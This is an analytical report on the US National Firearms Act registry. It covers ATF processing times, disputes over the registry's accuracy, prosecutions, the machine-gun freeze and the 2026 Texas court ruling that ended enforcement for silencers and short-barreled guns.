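Electronic filing seems the best explanation for ATF's increased output. It accounted for 98.5% of the forms ATF received in the first half of 2026. A clean electronic application from an individual needs little handling after the FBI clears it, so output can rise quickly when more of them arrive. ATF's July 2026 press release credits "continued modernization, process improvements and efforts to increase operational efficiency" and gives no staffing figures. ATF also seems to have put Form 4s ahead of Form 1s, which would explain why buyers waited a week while people making their own firearms waited two months. Cekada warned senators in May that the results were "not sustainable" without adequate funding. Agency heads usually say this at budget hearings, but it may also mean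 that the gains came partly from staff working harder.

On November 5, ATF had still not finished about 18,000 of the Form 1s and 22,000 of the Form 4s it had received that year. At the recent pace, 18,000 Form 1s would take more than three weeks to finish, but those finished in October had waited an average of five days. Many of the remaining cases are probably hard ones.

### Burden or cooling-off period?

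Gun Owners of America called the October 2025 furlough an "unconstitutional delay" of the right to buy NFA items. The House committee that asked ATF about shutdowns wrote that the agency should keep prioritizing forms to protect Second Amendment rights.

The waiting-time figures support this side of the argument. ATF cut the wait from 280 days to less than two weeks while applying the same legal test and the same FBI check, so most of the 280 days can't have been spent on checks that might have justified the wait. Since ATF approves nearly everybody, almost all of the delay fell on people who were entitled to the item. Whether the delay was unconstitutional depends on whether the Second Amendment protects silencers. The complaint about delay is also much weaker when the wait is four days rather than 280, but Gun Owners of America would object to having to ask permission even if approval were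 instant.

The argument that a wait is useful in itself comes mostly from the debate over ordinary guns. Supporters of waiting periods argue that a few days' delay gives someone in a rage or a suicidal crisis time to calm down. This is reasonable for a first handgun but harder to apply to silencers, since a silencer is no use without a gun and the buyer has often owned one for years. Someone in a crisis could also buy an ordinary rifle the same afternoon. And the NFA never set a minimum wait. The length depended on ATF's workload, so a buyer might have waited nine months in 2021 and three days in 2026.

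Smoking Gun's *Trump’s ATF Boasts of “Wins” After “Shift in Priorities”* (2026) criticizes the faster approvals, suggesting that ATF now puts speed ahead of thoroughness. Its example is a man who registered a potato as a silencer in January. The approval is embarrassing, but the check on the applicant is what protects the public, and nothing in the story suggests that ATF skipped it.

Smoking Gun also notes that police recovered more silencers from crime scenes between 2018 and 2024. The number of registered silencers was growing quickly too, so recoveries would probably have risen regardless of the wait. A better test would compare people ATF approved in slow years with those it approved in fast years, and count how many in each group committed a crime with the item soon after approval. The sudden drop in waiting times makes this comparison possible, but it would need records on individual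 owners, which ATF's published totals don't include.

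## Record errors, prosecutions and weapons outside the registry

A study of individual owners would depend on the accuracy of the registry's records, which critics have disputed since the 1990s. Errors matter more here than in most government files because prosecutors use the registry to prove a crime. When ATF can't find a record of someone's machine gun, the missing record is evidence that the person holds it illegally.

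### The error-rate dispute

In October 1995 Thomas Busey, who ran the ATF branch that keeps the registry, gave a videotaped training talk to colleagues at headquarters. He told them that ATF staff always testify in court that the database is "100 percent accurate", but that this "may not be 100 percent true". He said the error rate had been "between 49 and 50 percent" when he took over a year earlier.

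The remarks reached the Congressional Record the next summer. In *Institutional Perjury*, Funderburk (1996), a North Carolina congressman, reproduced an article by a retired Justice Department lawyer who practiced firearms law and was openly critical of ATF. In any case about an unregistered weapon, an ATF official has to swear, in person or in a certificate, that a diligent search found no registration, or found one in somebody else's name. The lawyer accused the agency of routine perjury.

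Busey's figure seems to be the share of entries with any mistake, since he went on to say that his listeners could imagine what it implied for the registry as a whole. It is hard to interpret because a mistyped caliber and a lost registration would both count as errors, though the lost registration is more dangerous to an owner. According to Arms and the Law's *Tom Busey "Rollcall" video*, a blog post about the tape, he also said that his new controls had cut the rate to 8%. If that rate held across the 728,000 weapons then in the database, about 58,000 records would still have been wrong. Busey had also heard of agents who raided an owner over a supposedly unregistered gun, and the owner then produced an approved Form 4.

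The Justice Department sent the transcript of the tape to defendants and their lawyers around the country. In May 1996 the transcript helped the defense of John LeaSure, a licensed manufacturer in Virginia. LeaSure had approval to transfer five machine guns, but he changed his mind and voided the transfers, as the law allowed. He said he had faxed the voided forms to ATF, and his phone records showed a 21-minute call from his fax machine to ATF's that day. The registry still listed the guns under another name, so prosecutors charged him with possessing them illegally. ATF's witness testified that the agency had no record of the voided transfers, but admitted under cross-examination that it had recently moved two examiners to other jobs for shredding registration documents to avoid working on them. The judge read the Busey transcript and dismissed all five counts.

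In 1997 a House committee chairman asked the inspector general of the Treasury Department, which then included ATF, to audit the registry. The request followed complaints from Eric Larson, a researcher who had testified to Congress about registry errors and who described the audit's results in *Small Arms Review* in 2000. In each of two reports issued in late 1998, the auditors found that the data might not be accurate or reliable. They estimated that more than 100,000 weapons were registered to people who, according to ATF, were dead. That would be about one weapon in seven if the registry was still near the size Busey gave. Some of those weapons had presumably passed to relatives who never applied for a transfer.

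ATF told Larson in 1999 that it had given the auditors its figures on the understanding that they were "not accurate", because some of the database's reporting functions did not work. Larson objected that neither audit report mentioned such a warning. Larson is a party to the dispute, but ATF's explanation supports his main complaint.

### The 2007 review

Congress later moved ATF to the Justice Department, and letters from worried owners prompted another investigation, reported in the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *National Firearms Registration and Transfer Record* (2007). The reviewers interviewed 58 ATF officials and staff, visited the registry's office in West Virginia, and watched a demonstration of the database. They also surveyed the ATF investigators who inspect gun dealers, who are well placed to notice errors because they compare the weapons on a dealer's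 shelves with a list from the registry. Of 609 invited, 334 replied, and 299 of those had inspected a dealer with NFA weapons.

Of the 299, 46.5% said the list did not match the inventory always or most of the time. About 44% said the registry was at fault always or most of the time, and 2% said the dealer was. These percentages are close to Busey's 49–50% but measure something different, since one bad entry for a dealer with 200 silencers produces a mismatch even though the other 199 records are right. One dealer, a board member of the National Firearms Act Trade and Collectors Association, estimated that the lists used at his inspections were 25 to 30 percent inaccurate.

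By contrast, all 27 ATF criminal investigators interviewed believed that the registry had never given them wrong information. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General attributed the difference to how staff retrieve the records. A standard program generates a dealer's inventory list, so the list repeats any errors in the records. For a criminal case, a specialist tries many searches on the weapon and the suspect and reads each result. The manual search is better, but an investigator would rarely learn that it had missed a record unless the suspect had the paperwork.

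Specialists had to run many searches because errors and gaps in the database made records hard to find. If a later application gave a different caliber or barrel length, the software could create two records for one weapon. Clerks entered a nine-millimeter caliber as ".9", ".9mm" or ".9m". Records for weapons registered before 1997 lacked the birth date or Social Security number included in newer records. When several weapons shared a form, changing one weapon's record could alter the others.

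The staff also added to the confusion. They had no official procedures manual, and some had written their own. One examiner said her supervisor told her to approve one applicant and refuse another with the same criminal charge on file, without explaining why.

ATF agreed with all eight of the review's recommendations, which included fixing the software and finishing an electronic filing system. Electronic filing is now nearly universal and should have prevented many typing errors, because clerks no longer copy from paper. But it doesn't correct old records, and a survey that is nearly twenty years old can't show how accurate the registry is today.

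### What a missing record means for an owner

The law requires every owner to keep the approved form. If an owner produces a form that does not match the registry, ATF assumes that the registry is wrong and corrects the entry. The form is therefore a second copy of the record, kept by the person with the most reason to look after it.

This safeguard seems to work well. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found no case in which a registry error had led to a wrongful seizure or prosecution. It asked ATF and the collectors' association for examples, and neither offered one. LeaSure's prosecution comes close to being such a case, but his position was unusual because he had the guns while the approved forms showed that they belonged to someone else. The reviewers' list of methods doesn't include a search of court files, where more cases like his might be found.

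An owner who has lost the form is in more trouble if ATF has lost the record too. Since the Gun Control Act of 1968, private owners have had no ordinary way to register an existing weapon. Congress opened one amnesty, from November 2 to December 1, 1968, when people registered about 65,000 weapons without risking prosecution or having to provide fingerprints or photographs. The law allows further amnesties of up to 90 days each. Larson wanted one to correct the records, but ATF sent Congress a list of ten disadvantages. Larson also reported that ATF had restored some missing records when heirs produced valid papers, but had apparently confiscated other weapons that had probably been registered.

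### Penalties and prosecutions

A person commits a crime by possessing an unregistered NFA item or one registered to somebody else, by transferring one without approval, or by lying on an application. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine. The government can also take the weapon, and a conviction bars the person from having any gun. Prosecutors don't have to show that anyone used the weapon, or planned to use it, in another crime.

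From early on, officials saw the practical value of the National Firearms Act (NFA) as letting them prosecute people who had unregistered weapons. In 1936 the *New York Times* reported that only one buyer had paid the law's $200 transfer tax. A Justice Department spokesman responded that the department didn't expect "gangsters to come forward to register their weapons", but that the law let it prosecute anyone it caught with an unregistered one. *Threat to American Freedom* (Williams, 2026), an America First Policy Institute report that argues for dismantling the NFA, quotes the response.

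Busey's talk gives a rough idea of how many cases followed. According to the article that Funderburk reproduced, ATF staff testified or certified that a weapon was unregistered 880 times in 1995. That number is more than thirty years old, and it includes civil cases to confiscate weapons as well as prosecutions, so the number of people charged would have been lower. In 2006 ATF seized 3,030 NFA weapons:

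| Type | Seized in 2006 |
|---|---|
| Machine guns | 1,280 |
| Silencers | 571 |
| Sawed-off shotguns and rifles | 550 |
| Destructive devices | 415 |
| "Any other weapons" | 214 |

A few of these were registered weapons that ATF took during dealer inspections.

Prosecutors seldom charged licensed businesses. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General counted 15 licensees charged under the NFA between 2000 and 2006, about two a year, out of 230 charged with any offense. Most NFA defendants must therefore have come from outside the licensed trade, although the manufacturer in LeaSure ended up in court over a disputed record. Nine in ten inspectors hadn't referred a single dealer to criminal investigators over a registry mismatch in the previous year. ATF had few milder options, because it can't suspend or revoke a dealer's license for NFA violations alone.

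More recent figures cover gun crime in general. ATF announced in July 2026 that it had referred 155% more cases for possible prosecution in 2025 than in 2024, including cases of gun trafficking and straw purchasing (buying a gun for someone else). Smoking Gun found that ATF's fact sheets show 3,137 fewer firearm cases in fiscal 2025, a 28% drop, which implies a total of about 8,100, down from 11,200. The two counts may cover different kinds of cases, but they can't both describe the overall trend. The fact sheets also show that ATF inspected 8,472 dealers that year, 1,224 fewer than the year before, and lost 135 inspectors. Checks of registered inventory therefore probably became rarer even before ATF stopped enforcing registration for most items.

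### The closed list of machine guns

In April 1986 Representative William Hughes of New Jersey proposed an amendment to a bill that otherwise loosened several gun laws. The House adopted it by voice vote, and President Reagan signed the bill on May 19. Since then, private buyers have been limited to machine guns that someone lawfully owned before that date. Newer ones can go to police and the military, and licensed businesses can hold them for limited purposes.

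ATF's June 2025 figures, which Williams cites, list 2,382,403 machine guns in the registry, of which private people may buy only 234,718. The smaller number probably overstates how many are available, because ATF warns that some of those guns may be abroad, in government hands or no longer working. Nobody can replace a gun that its owner destroys or exports, so the stock can only shrink.

The registry as a whole held 391,532 machine guns in 2006, about a sixth of the 2.4 million it held in 2025. Almost all of the growth must be guns that private buyers can't have, and nine out of ten registered machine guns are now closed to them.

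### Conversion devices

Conversion devices, parts that make an ordinary gun fire automatically, spread without entering the registry. The law counts them as machine guns even when they aren't installed, and private people can't lawfully register new ones.

The numbers come from a letter in which the attorneys general of 17 states opposed an ATF proposal. Raoul and Campbell (2026), in *Comments to Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, collected figures from ATF's trafficking reports:

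| What was counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Machine guns stolen from licensed businesses | 2017–2021 | 59 |
| Machine guns recovered in crimes and traced to police agencies | 2019–2023 | 208 |
| Suspected conversion devices that police recovered and ATF traced | 2019 | 658 |
| Suspected conversion devices that police recovered and ATF traced | 2023 | 5,816 |

The conversion figures rose almost ninefold in four years. Some of the rise may reflect police learning to recognize the devices and send them to ATF, but even if that doubled the count, the number of devices would still have more than quadrupled.

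Neither the registry nor the 1986 freeze can do much directly about the trade in conversion devices. Transfer approval stops a dealer from handing a machine gun to an unapproved buyer, but people who trade in these devices don't apply for it. The law can still punish anyone caught with one, without proof of a separate crime. The Justice Department described this use of the law in 1936.

The freeze seems unlikely to explain much of the rise, though it might make illegal devices more attractive by leaving people who want a machine gun with few lawful alternatives. It was already 33 years old in 2019, when the count was still in the hundreds, and a person planning a crime would have little reason to submit fingerprints even if new machine guns were for sale.

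### Dealers, police and government contractors

Some people can lawfully get machine guns that the general public can't, and each exemption depends on someone giving an honest reason. A dealer who has paid the special occupational tax can get a newer machine gun as a sales sample, but ATF's regulations call for letters from government agencies that need the model or want to see a demonstration. If a police chief signs a letter for a gun the department has no interest in, the dealer gets a new machine gun with a valid registration. Federal prosecutors have charged police chiefs and dealers over such letters. An audit of the registry wouldn't catch the fraud, because the entry would accurately record the weapon and its holder, and only the reason for approval would be false.

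Honest mistakes can have a similar effect. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General described a machine gun that a police agency sold to a dealer for $10,000 with ATF's approval. When the dealer tried to resell it, ATF realized it should not have approved the first sale, and it canceled both. The dealer couldn't keep the gun, and the agency couldn't afford to return the money. In another case, an examiner forgot to stamp a form "restricted", and the mistake was discovered only when a later owner tried to sell the weapon.

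Makers of weapons for the US government have their own exemption. They must destroy or export any leftovers that the government has rejected or no longer wants, unless ATF grants an individual exception that allows late registration. In July 2026 ATF proposed to let these makers register leftovers within 15 days of learning that the government wouldn't take them, and then sell them. ATF estimated that makers of destructive devices alone would earn an extra $611.3 million a year in profit.

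Raoul and Campbell argued that this would reward overproduction and leave more unregistered weapons in warehouses, where thieves could take them. Their theft figures show that the risk exists but not how large it is. Businesses reported 322 silencers stolen between 2017 and 2021, and carriers or shippers lost another 396 to theft or misplacement in 2022 and 2023. Several million silencers were in circulation by then. The profit estimate supports their argument better, because a manufacturer that can sell its surplus has less reason to avoid making it.

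### When the line moves: braced pistols

A rule change can also extend the registry to weapons people already own. In January 2023 the attorney general signed a rule on stabilizing braces, attachments at the back of a pistol that help the shooter hold it steady. Some owners also put the brace against the shoulder like a rifle stock. ATF classified most pistols with braces as short-barreled rifles, which made them NFA items. Owners who wanted to keep them unchanged had until May 31, 2023 to apply for registration on Form 1.

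A federal court later threw out the rule nationwide, finding it arbitrary and too different from the version on which ATF had invited public comment. By then, owners had filed applications that ATF hadn't finished processing. In its notice to them, ATF did not say how many there were, only "many individuals". It let them withdraw their applications until November 10, 2025, almost two and a half years after the original deadline, and said it would process the rest.

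Withdrawal wasn't the right choice for everyone. Some owners may have replaced the brace with a regular shoulder stock because they expected approval. Their guns would count as short-barreled rifles even without the rule, so these owners still needed to register them.

Congress handled a similar problem more gently in 1960. The NFA then covered rifles with barrels under 18 inches, and some popular sporting rifles fell just short. Williams thinks they were mostly M1 carbines, a military rifle with a 17.75-inch barrel that many soldiers had brought home. Congress lowered the limit to 16 inches, which brought the owners within the law without requiring them to do anything. When ATF reclassified certain shotguns as destructive devices in 1994, it instead opened a registration period for their owners, which was still running in 2000.

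In all three cases, whether the owners were breaking the law depended on a measurement or a classification, not on anything they had done. Most owners don't follow federal rulemaking, so some will always miss a registration deadline. Such surprises undermine a registry that relies on people coming forward, because an owner who misses the deadline has a reason to stay hidden.

### Does low crime show that registration works?

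Supporters and opponents of the registry largely agree that people seldom commit crimes with registered items, but they draw opposite conclusions from this. The attorneys general attribute the rarity of these crimes to strict control and see it as a reason to keep that control. Williams sees the same rarity as proof that silencers and short-barreled guns aren't dangerous enough to need control.

The evidence for this is also weaker than either side suggests. Raoul and Campbell point out that ATF's main national tables, covering 1,922,577 crime guns traced from 2017 to 2021, have no category for machine guns, silencers or destructive devices. That may reflect how ATF drew up the tables more than how often such weapons were traced. ATF's state figures for 2023 do count machine guns, which made up 129 of 22,973 traced guns in Illinois and 40 of 3,487 in Massachusetts. Many of those were probably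 conversion devices, but the totals don't separate them from registered weapons.

Rarity alone would keep the number of crimes with these machine guns low. President Johnson said in 1968 that Americans owned more than 160 million guns. The 234,718 machine guns open to private buyers would make up about 0.15% of that total. If people misused them as often as other guns, we would expect about 2,800 of them among the crime guns traced from 2017 to 2021, or 560 a year. The expected number should be lower, because Americans own many more guns now. So a small count wouldn't prove much unless it fell well below a few hundred a year.

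Price is another possible explanation. In 1934 the $200 tax was about half the average yearly income, which helps explain why only one buyer had paid it by 1936. Inflation later made the tax easier to afford, but the 1986 freeze made machine guns scarce, and the dealer in the canceled sale paid $10,000 for one. Somebody planning a robbery is unlikely to spend that much on a weapon registered in their name.

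The self-selection that may explain ATF's high approval rate could also keep crime low, because careful people apply and would probably have behaved well without a registry. They also know they could lose an expensive collection if they commit a crime.

Silencers are a better test of the registry than machine guns because they are no longer rare. Americans owned about 285,000 in 2010 and 6.4 million by June 2026. In 1986 an ATF official told Congress that the great majority of silencers the agency came across were homemade or built from kits. Current figures on how many recovered silencers are registered would show whether that is still true. If it is, the growth in lawful ownership has added little to crime.

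Gun-control groups have a more specific account of how registration prevents crime. In a brief filed in a Missouri lawsuit over the NFA, *Brief of Brady Center to Prevent Gun Violence, Everytown for Gun Safety* (2025), the Brady Center, Everytown and Giffords Law Center argue that serial numbers and recorded transfers let investigators trace a weapon from its maker to its last lawful owner. They also argue that requiring fingerprints and photographs discourages people from buying for somebody else. Private sales need approval too, so an owner who sells a short-barreled shotgun to a stranger without it commits a felony.

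The argument about private sales is the strongest of these, because federal law doesn't require background checks on private sales of ordinary guns. Tracing helps only when the police recover a registered weapon, and the conversion devices that police now often find are unregistered. The argument about deterrence is plausible, but the groups support it with reasoning rather than data.

The Brady Center, Everytown and Giffords Law Center also list notorious crimes, among them the Columbine school shooting in 1999, the Virginia Beach shooting in 2019, and the killing of the UnitedHealthcare chief executive Brian Thompson in 2024. They don't say which of the weapons were registered. If a killer used an unregistered silencer, the crime shows why criminals want silencers, but the registry didn't prevent it. If the silencer was registered, the approval process didn't stop the buyer either. The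 crimes are therefore good evidence that the weapons are dangerous but weak evidence that registration reduces the danger. The groups' better example is a planned attack on a Masonic center in Milwaukee that depended on getting silencers, because it suggests that making them harder to get could disrupt an attack.

More broadly, Williams argues that criminals don't register weapons, so the registry's burden falls on people who obey the law. He cites a 2017 paper by an ATF official, which concluded that silencers shouldn't be considered a public safety threat that justifies NFA controls. In FBI figures, rifles of every kind account for about 2% of homicides and shotguns for 1%, compared with 10% for knives, so he expects controls on short-barreled rifles and shotguns to have no measurable effect on crime.

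We can't infer from those percentages what would happen without the controls. Short-barreled guns have been under the NFA since 1934, which could partly explain their small share of killings. Criminals don't register their guns, but they can go to prison just for possessing an unregistered one. Their refusal to register is a stronger argument against the paperwork that lawful owners face, because prosecutors could punish possession by banned people without a central list of everyone else.

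Williams's other objection is that a list of owners makes later confiscation possible. He shows that officials repeatedly wanted a wider registry. Attorney General Homer Cummings sought to add pistols in 1936 and all firearms in 1937, Attorney General Robert Jackson asked for universal registration in 1940, and President Johnson asked again in 1968. Congress refused every time. It did extend the NFA to destructive devices and close the machine-gun list, so the fear of expansion has some basis. But after more than ninety years most guns remain outside the registry, and the latest changes have loosened the law.

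ATF's decision to stop enforcing registration for silencers could show whether registration was holding down crime. If it was, silencers should appear more often at crime scenes as unregistered sales add up. Police could still count the silencers they recover, but ATF will no longer know who bought the new ones, so researchers will find it harder to tell whether the old process would have refused the offenders.

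## The 2026 court ruling and the end of enforcement for most items

Every federal law must rest on a power the Constitution gives Congress. Congress based the NFA on its power to tax, and courts accepted that basis for almost ninety years, until Congress cut the tax on most items to zero.

### Why the registry sat in the tax code

In 1934 courts read Congress's power to regulate commerce between the states narrowly. A federal permit rule that reached a sale between two neighbors would almost certainly have failed, as Judge James Wesley Hendrix observed in the August 2026 ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas. So Congress taxed the sale instead and justified the applications and the registry as ways of collecting the tax. It put the law in the Internal Revenue Code, and the Treasury Department administered it until Congress moved ATF to the Justice Department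 in 2002.

Congress cared less about raising money than about shrinking the trade. The $200 tax would be roughly $5,000 today, and a federal appeals court has described it as an explicit attempt to tax the weapons out of existence. A gun dealer named Sonzinsky, charged with failing to pay the law's annual dealer tax, argued that the tax was really a penalty on the gun trade, which only the states could impose. The Supreme Court rejected his argument in *Sonzinsky v. United States* (1937). The dealer tax raised some revenue, and the justices declined to look for hidden motives behind it. They also accepted the registration rules as an aid to collecting the tax.

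Sonzinsky's case concerned the dealer tax, but later courts extended its reasoning to the rules on making and transferring weapons. They called those rules a "web of regulation" that helped the government collect the transfer tax.

### Haynes and the 1968 rewrite

The original law also conflicted with the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to give evidence against themselves. It required people to register any listed weapon they had not made or acquired in compliance with the law, so the duty fell almost entirely on people who had already broken it. Someone with an illegal sawed-off shotgun could register it and give the government evidence of the earlier offense, or leave it unregistered and commit another crime by possessing it.

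Prosecutors charged Miles Haynes over an unregistered sawed-off shotgun, and he took this problem to the Supreme Court. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the justices ruled 7–1 that the Fifth Amendment gave him a full defense. They left the registry in place, but the government could no longer convict people like Haynes if they invoked the Fifth Amendment.

Congress rewrote the law later that year in the Gun Control Act. The act moved the duty to register from the person holding the weapon to the maker, importer or seller, who must get the weapon registered to its next owner before handing it over. It barred prosecutors from using what people put on their forms as evidence of earlier or simultaneous crimes, and it opened the one-month amnesty for existing owners. The Supreme Court upheld the new version in *United States v. Freed* (1971), a case about unregistered hand grenades.

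### A tax of zero

President Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act on July 4, 2025. Starting January 1, 2026, it cut the making and transfer taxes to $0 for all NFA items except machine guns and destructive devices. It left the application and registration rules unchanged. Some Republicans had wanted to remove silencers and short-barreled guns from the NFA. But the Senate passed the act under special rules for budget bills, and its parliamentarian advised that the wider repeal did not qualify.

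Silencer Shop Foundation, a Texas nonprofit, filed the first lawsuit the same day alongside gun makers, Gun Owners of America and other groups, and 15 states joined them. The states had a stake because their police agencies also have to file ATF forms for NFA weapons. A second group of Texas plaintiffs filed a nearly identical case, *Jensen v. ATF*, and Hendrix decided the two together.

All the plaintiffs argued that the rules for untaxed items exceeded Congress's powers and violated the Second Amendment. They later agreed that the judge could skip the Second Amendment claim if they won on the first. He ruled for them on Congress's powers and did not decide whether the Second Amendment protects silencers.

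### The judge's argument

Hendrix began with the Supreme Court's 2012 decision on the Affordable Care Act, which called revenue the "essential feature" of any tax. The taxes on making and transferring silencers now raise no revenue, so the application rules can't help to collect them. Hendrix also had a close precedent from the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court above his. After Congress cut the health law's payment for going without insurance to zero, the Fifth Circuit held in 2019 that the insurance requirement could no longer stand as a tax measure. The Supreme Court reversed that judgment in 2021 because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, and it didn't decide the tax question.

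The Justice Department, defending the law, pointed to the tax that Congress had kept, the special occupational tax of $500 a year for dealers and $1,000 for manufacturers and importers. Hendrix answered that this tax has its own registration rule, in a separate section that nobody had challenged. Businesses that pay it are mostly exempt from the transfer tax, and the justices in *Sonzinsky* had treated each tax as falling on a different activity. He concluded that Congress wrote the rules about individual weapons to collect the taxes on individual weapons.

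The department's fallback was the Necessary and Proper Clause, which lets Congress pass laws to carry out its listed powers. An ATF employee swore that the applications help the agency find tax evaders, because someone who keeps making or transferring silencers may be running a business without paying. Hendrix asked whether the rules were "plainly adapted" to collecting the occupational tax, and ATF's own figures persuaded him that they were not. They show how many of the untaxed items came from manufacturers who already owed the tax:

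| Item | Share made by qualified manufacturers, 2016–2020 |
|---|---|
| Silencers | 87.5% |
| Short-barreled rifles | 88% |
| "Any other weapons" | 97% |
| Short-barreled shotguns | 98.5% |

Hendrix estimated that the rules could help find an untaxed business in only about 1 to 12% of cases. ATF also reported that it had disapproved 691 applications in 2025 over problems with the occupational tax. Hendrix compared that number with the nearly 2.2 million weapons transferred that year and calculated a rate of 0.03%.

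These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Hendrix divided applications by weapons, though one form can cover many weapons. Dividing instead by the 1.5 million forms ATF processed in fiscal 2025 still gives a share under 0.05%. More importantly, counting the businesses ATF caught doesn't measure how many others pay because they know ATF checks.

His other reason, which doesn't depend on numbers, is that if such a loose link to a tax were enough, Congress could tax grocers $1 and then require applications and fingerprints from anyone buying broccoli, to make sure no grocer was evading the tax.

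Hendrix also held that ATF can't claim to use registration to prosecute tax evaders, because the 1968 limit on evidence keeps registration information out of criminal cases. He seems to have overstated the limit, which covers only offenses committed before or at the time of registration. A registration could still be evidence of later evasion.

That left the power to regulate commerce. In Hendrix's view, a court can uphold a law only under a power that Congress actually used, so he looked in the text for signs that Congress had used this one. The 1934 preamble describes a tax, and the rules on making and transferring weapons appear under the heading "Taxes". They apply to a silencer made at home from household objects as much as to one shipped across the country. Two other NFA provisions do mention imports or interstate commerce, which suggested to him that Congress left commerce out of the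 rest on purpose. In 1938 Congress also passed a separate gun law, the ancestor of today's dealer-licensing rules, that expressly regulated interstate commerce.

### How strong are the replies?

The plaintiffs had challenged all the rules for untaxed items at once, so they had to show that the rules were invalid in every case. The Justice Department's best reply was that these items typically move through an interstate market, which is hard to deny. The retailer Silencer Central, for example, later announced that it would ship silencers to 30,000 dealers across the country (Lickenbrock, 2026, *ATF Stops Enforcing National Firearms Act*). If the commerce power counts at all, the plaintiffs probably lose. The case therefore depends on whether a court may rely on a power that Congress didn't invoke.

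The department cited a 1948 Supreme Court decision which held that a law's validity doesn't depend on Congress naming the right power. The health-care decision also helps the department, because the Supreme Court upheld the insurance payment as a tax based on how it worked in practice, even though Congress had called it a penalty. By the same approach, a law that controls the making, importing, leasing and selling of goods looks like a regulation of commerce, whatever heading Congress put on it. Hendrix answered that the justices had found features of a tax in the health law, such as revenue and collection by the Internal Revenue Service, while he found no comparable sign of the commerce power in the rules before him.

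The department also had a precedent from the Fifth Circuit, which hears appeals from Hendrix's court. *United States v. Ardoin* (1994) upheld NFA convictions over machine guns that ATF would no longer register or tax after the 1986 freeze. The majority wrote that the NFA could rest on the commerce power or on the "preserved, but unused, power to tax".

Hendrix didn't follow the remark about commerce because the Fifth Circuit hadn't needed it to decide the case, it conflicted with the court's earlier decisions, and the Supreme Court had since tightened the limits on the commerce power. The remark about an unused tax might also help the government, because Congress could restore the silencer tax at any time. But the government would have to stretch the precedent, because the statute still set a $200 rate for machine guns in 1994 and the rate for silencers is now zero. A trial judge has to follow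 binding decisions of the court above, and an appeal would have tested whether Hendrix read this one correctly.

Gun-control groups and their allies rely mainly on public safety arguments. The Brady Center, Everytown and Giffords filed briefs in the Texas case, as did Baltimore, Columbus and Harris County, Texas. State attorneys general argued similarly in a September 2026 comment on ATF's plan for leftover government-contract weapons (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). They called registration the "load-bearing wall" of the law and quoted the Supreme Court's description of the NFA as "a regulatory measure in the interest of the public safety".

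That description, from *Freed*, shows that the justices saw the registry as more than a way to raise revenue. But the case was about self-incrimination and what a defendant has to know, and the justices weren't deciding which power Congress had used. Safety is a good reason for Congress to pass a new law, but it doesn't by itself give Congress the constitutional power it needed to pass the old one.

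### From the plaintiffs to everyone

Hendrix's order protected only the 15 states and their agencies, the groups' members, and customers of the businesses involved. Customers were protected only for items they got through those businesses. The Supreme Court had held in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that federal judges probably can't issue orders that protect everyone in the country.

The plaintiffs had complained that a limited order covering millions of people would be unworkable. Hendrix replied that any practical difficulty was the government's problem. He also noted that challenges to the NFA were pending in Missouri and Kentucky, and that a nationwide order would cut them short.

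The judge delayed the order for seven days so that the government could ask a higher court to block it, but the government let the week pass without asking. *Trump DOJ Allows Lapse in NFA Enforcement* (Lickenbrock, 2026) reports that Gun Owners of America held an event just after midnight on August 13 at the Silencer Shop's store in Leander, Texas. A state legislator and a YouTube personality each bought a silencer there the way they would buy an ordinary gun.

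Meanwhile, politicians were pressing the department not to appeal. In a letter of August 11 (Office of Senator Daines, 2026), a group of lawmakers said they had told the department twice in late 2025 that the registration rules could not remain in force without the taxes. When Representative Andrew Clyde announced that there would be no appeal, the department answered that declining to seek a delay "is different than not appealing". *DOJ letting Texas gun ruling take effect leaves 2A activists hopeful* (Deese, 2026) reported that week that gun owners and dealers still didn't know their legal position.

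On October 9, ATF announced that Attorney General Todd Blanche had decided not to appeal and, as a matter of policy, to treat everyone as the order treated the plaintiffs. ATF's director, Robert Cekada, told Richer that this was the "best and fairest thing to do" because it avoided a confusing patchwork. The Justice Department had defended the rules in court for more than a year. Lickenbrock cites a CBS report that President Trump asked the department not to appeal.

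Everytown's president, John Feinblatt, accused Cekada of trying to pick and choose which federal gun laws to enforce. The objection has some merit. The order bound the government only toward the plaintiffs, so ATF chose to stop enforcement for everyone else. Prosecutors always decide which cases are worth bringing, but ATF announced in advance that it would not enforce a set of requirements that Congress had left in place and no appeals court had struck down.

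Hendrix's reasoning didn't depend on who the plaintiffs were. Yet under his order alone, two neighbors could buy the same silencer on the same day, and only the one who went to a shop the order covered would be safe from prosecution. In an October 14 memo that Lickenbrock quotes, ATF argued that people who hadn't sued, or couldn't pay for a lawyer, deserved the same treatment as the plaintiffs. But by extending the result without appealing, the department ensured that no higher court would review the Texas ruling.

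### What remains in force

| Subject | Position after October 9, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Machine guns and destructive devices | ATF enforces approval, registration and the $200 tax in full |
| Silencers, short-barreled guns, "any other weapons" | ATF doesn't enforce approval, registration, tax-stamp or NFA marking rules, and registration is voluntary in most states |
| Dealers, manufacturers and importers | They still need a federal license, and businesses in NFA items still owe the special occupational tax |
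| Sales by licensed dealers | The buyer fills in the standard purchase form and passes a background check |
| State and local law | Unchanged |

Dealers who sell short-barreled rifles and shotguns also still need the Attorney General's specific authorization under a separate federal law that Hendrix's ruling did not affect.

State law matters most to ordinary owners. About 15 states require people to go through the federal process, Richer reports, so ATF still expects buyers there to register. If ATF had closed the registry to silencers, those buyers could not have complied with their own state's law. ATF warned that police and prosecutors elsewhere can also charge people who have unregistered items under state and local law. On October 16 Cori Mills, the acting attorney general of Alaska, one of the states that sued, asked the next legislature to fix inconsistencies between state and federal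 gun law.

### Registering by choice

Lickenbrock quotes ATF's warning that enforcement could resume if Congress imposed a new tax, a court overturned the injunction, or the Justice Department changed its policy. Trump, however, said of the change at a rally in Montana that "it's already done and I can't do anything about it". A small tax would probably answer Hendrix's main objection, because he asked only that a tax raise some revenue. Congress could also pass the rules again under the commerce power.

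If enforcement returned, people who had bought silencers without registering them would be at risk. ATF says the law treats an unregistered item as contraband, that its owner generally can't register it later, and that nothing would automatically exempt items acquired during the period of non-enforcement. Late registration is unavailable because the 1968 rewrite ended registration by the possessor to solve the problem in *Haynes*. The plaintiffs are safer than other owners because Hendrix's order also binds future officials, while everyone else relies on a policy that the next attorney general can withdraw.

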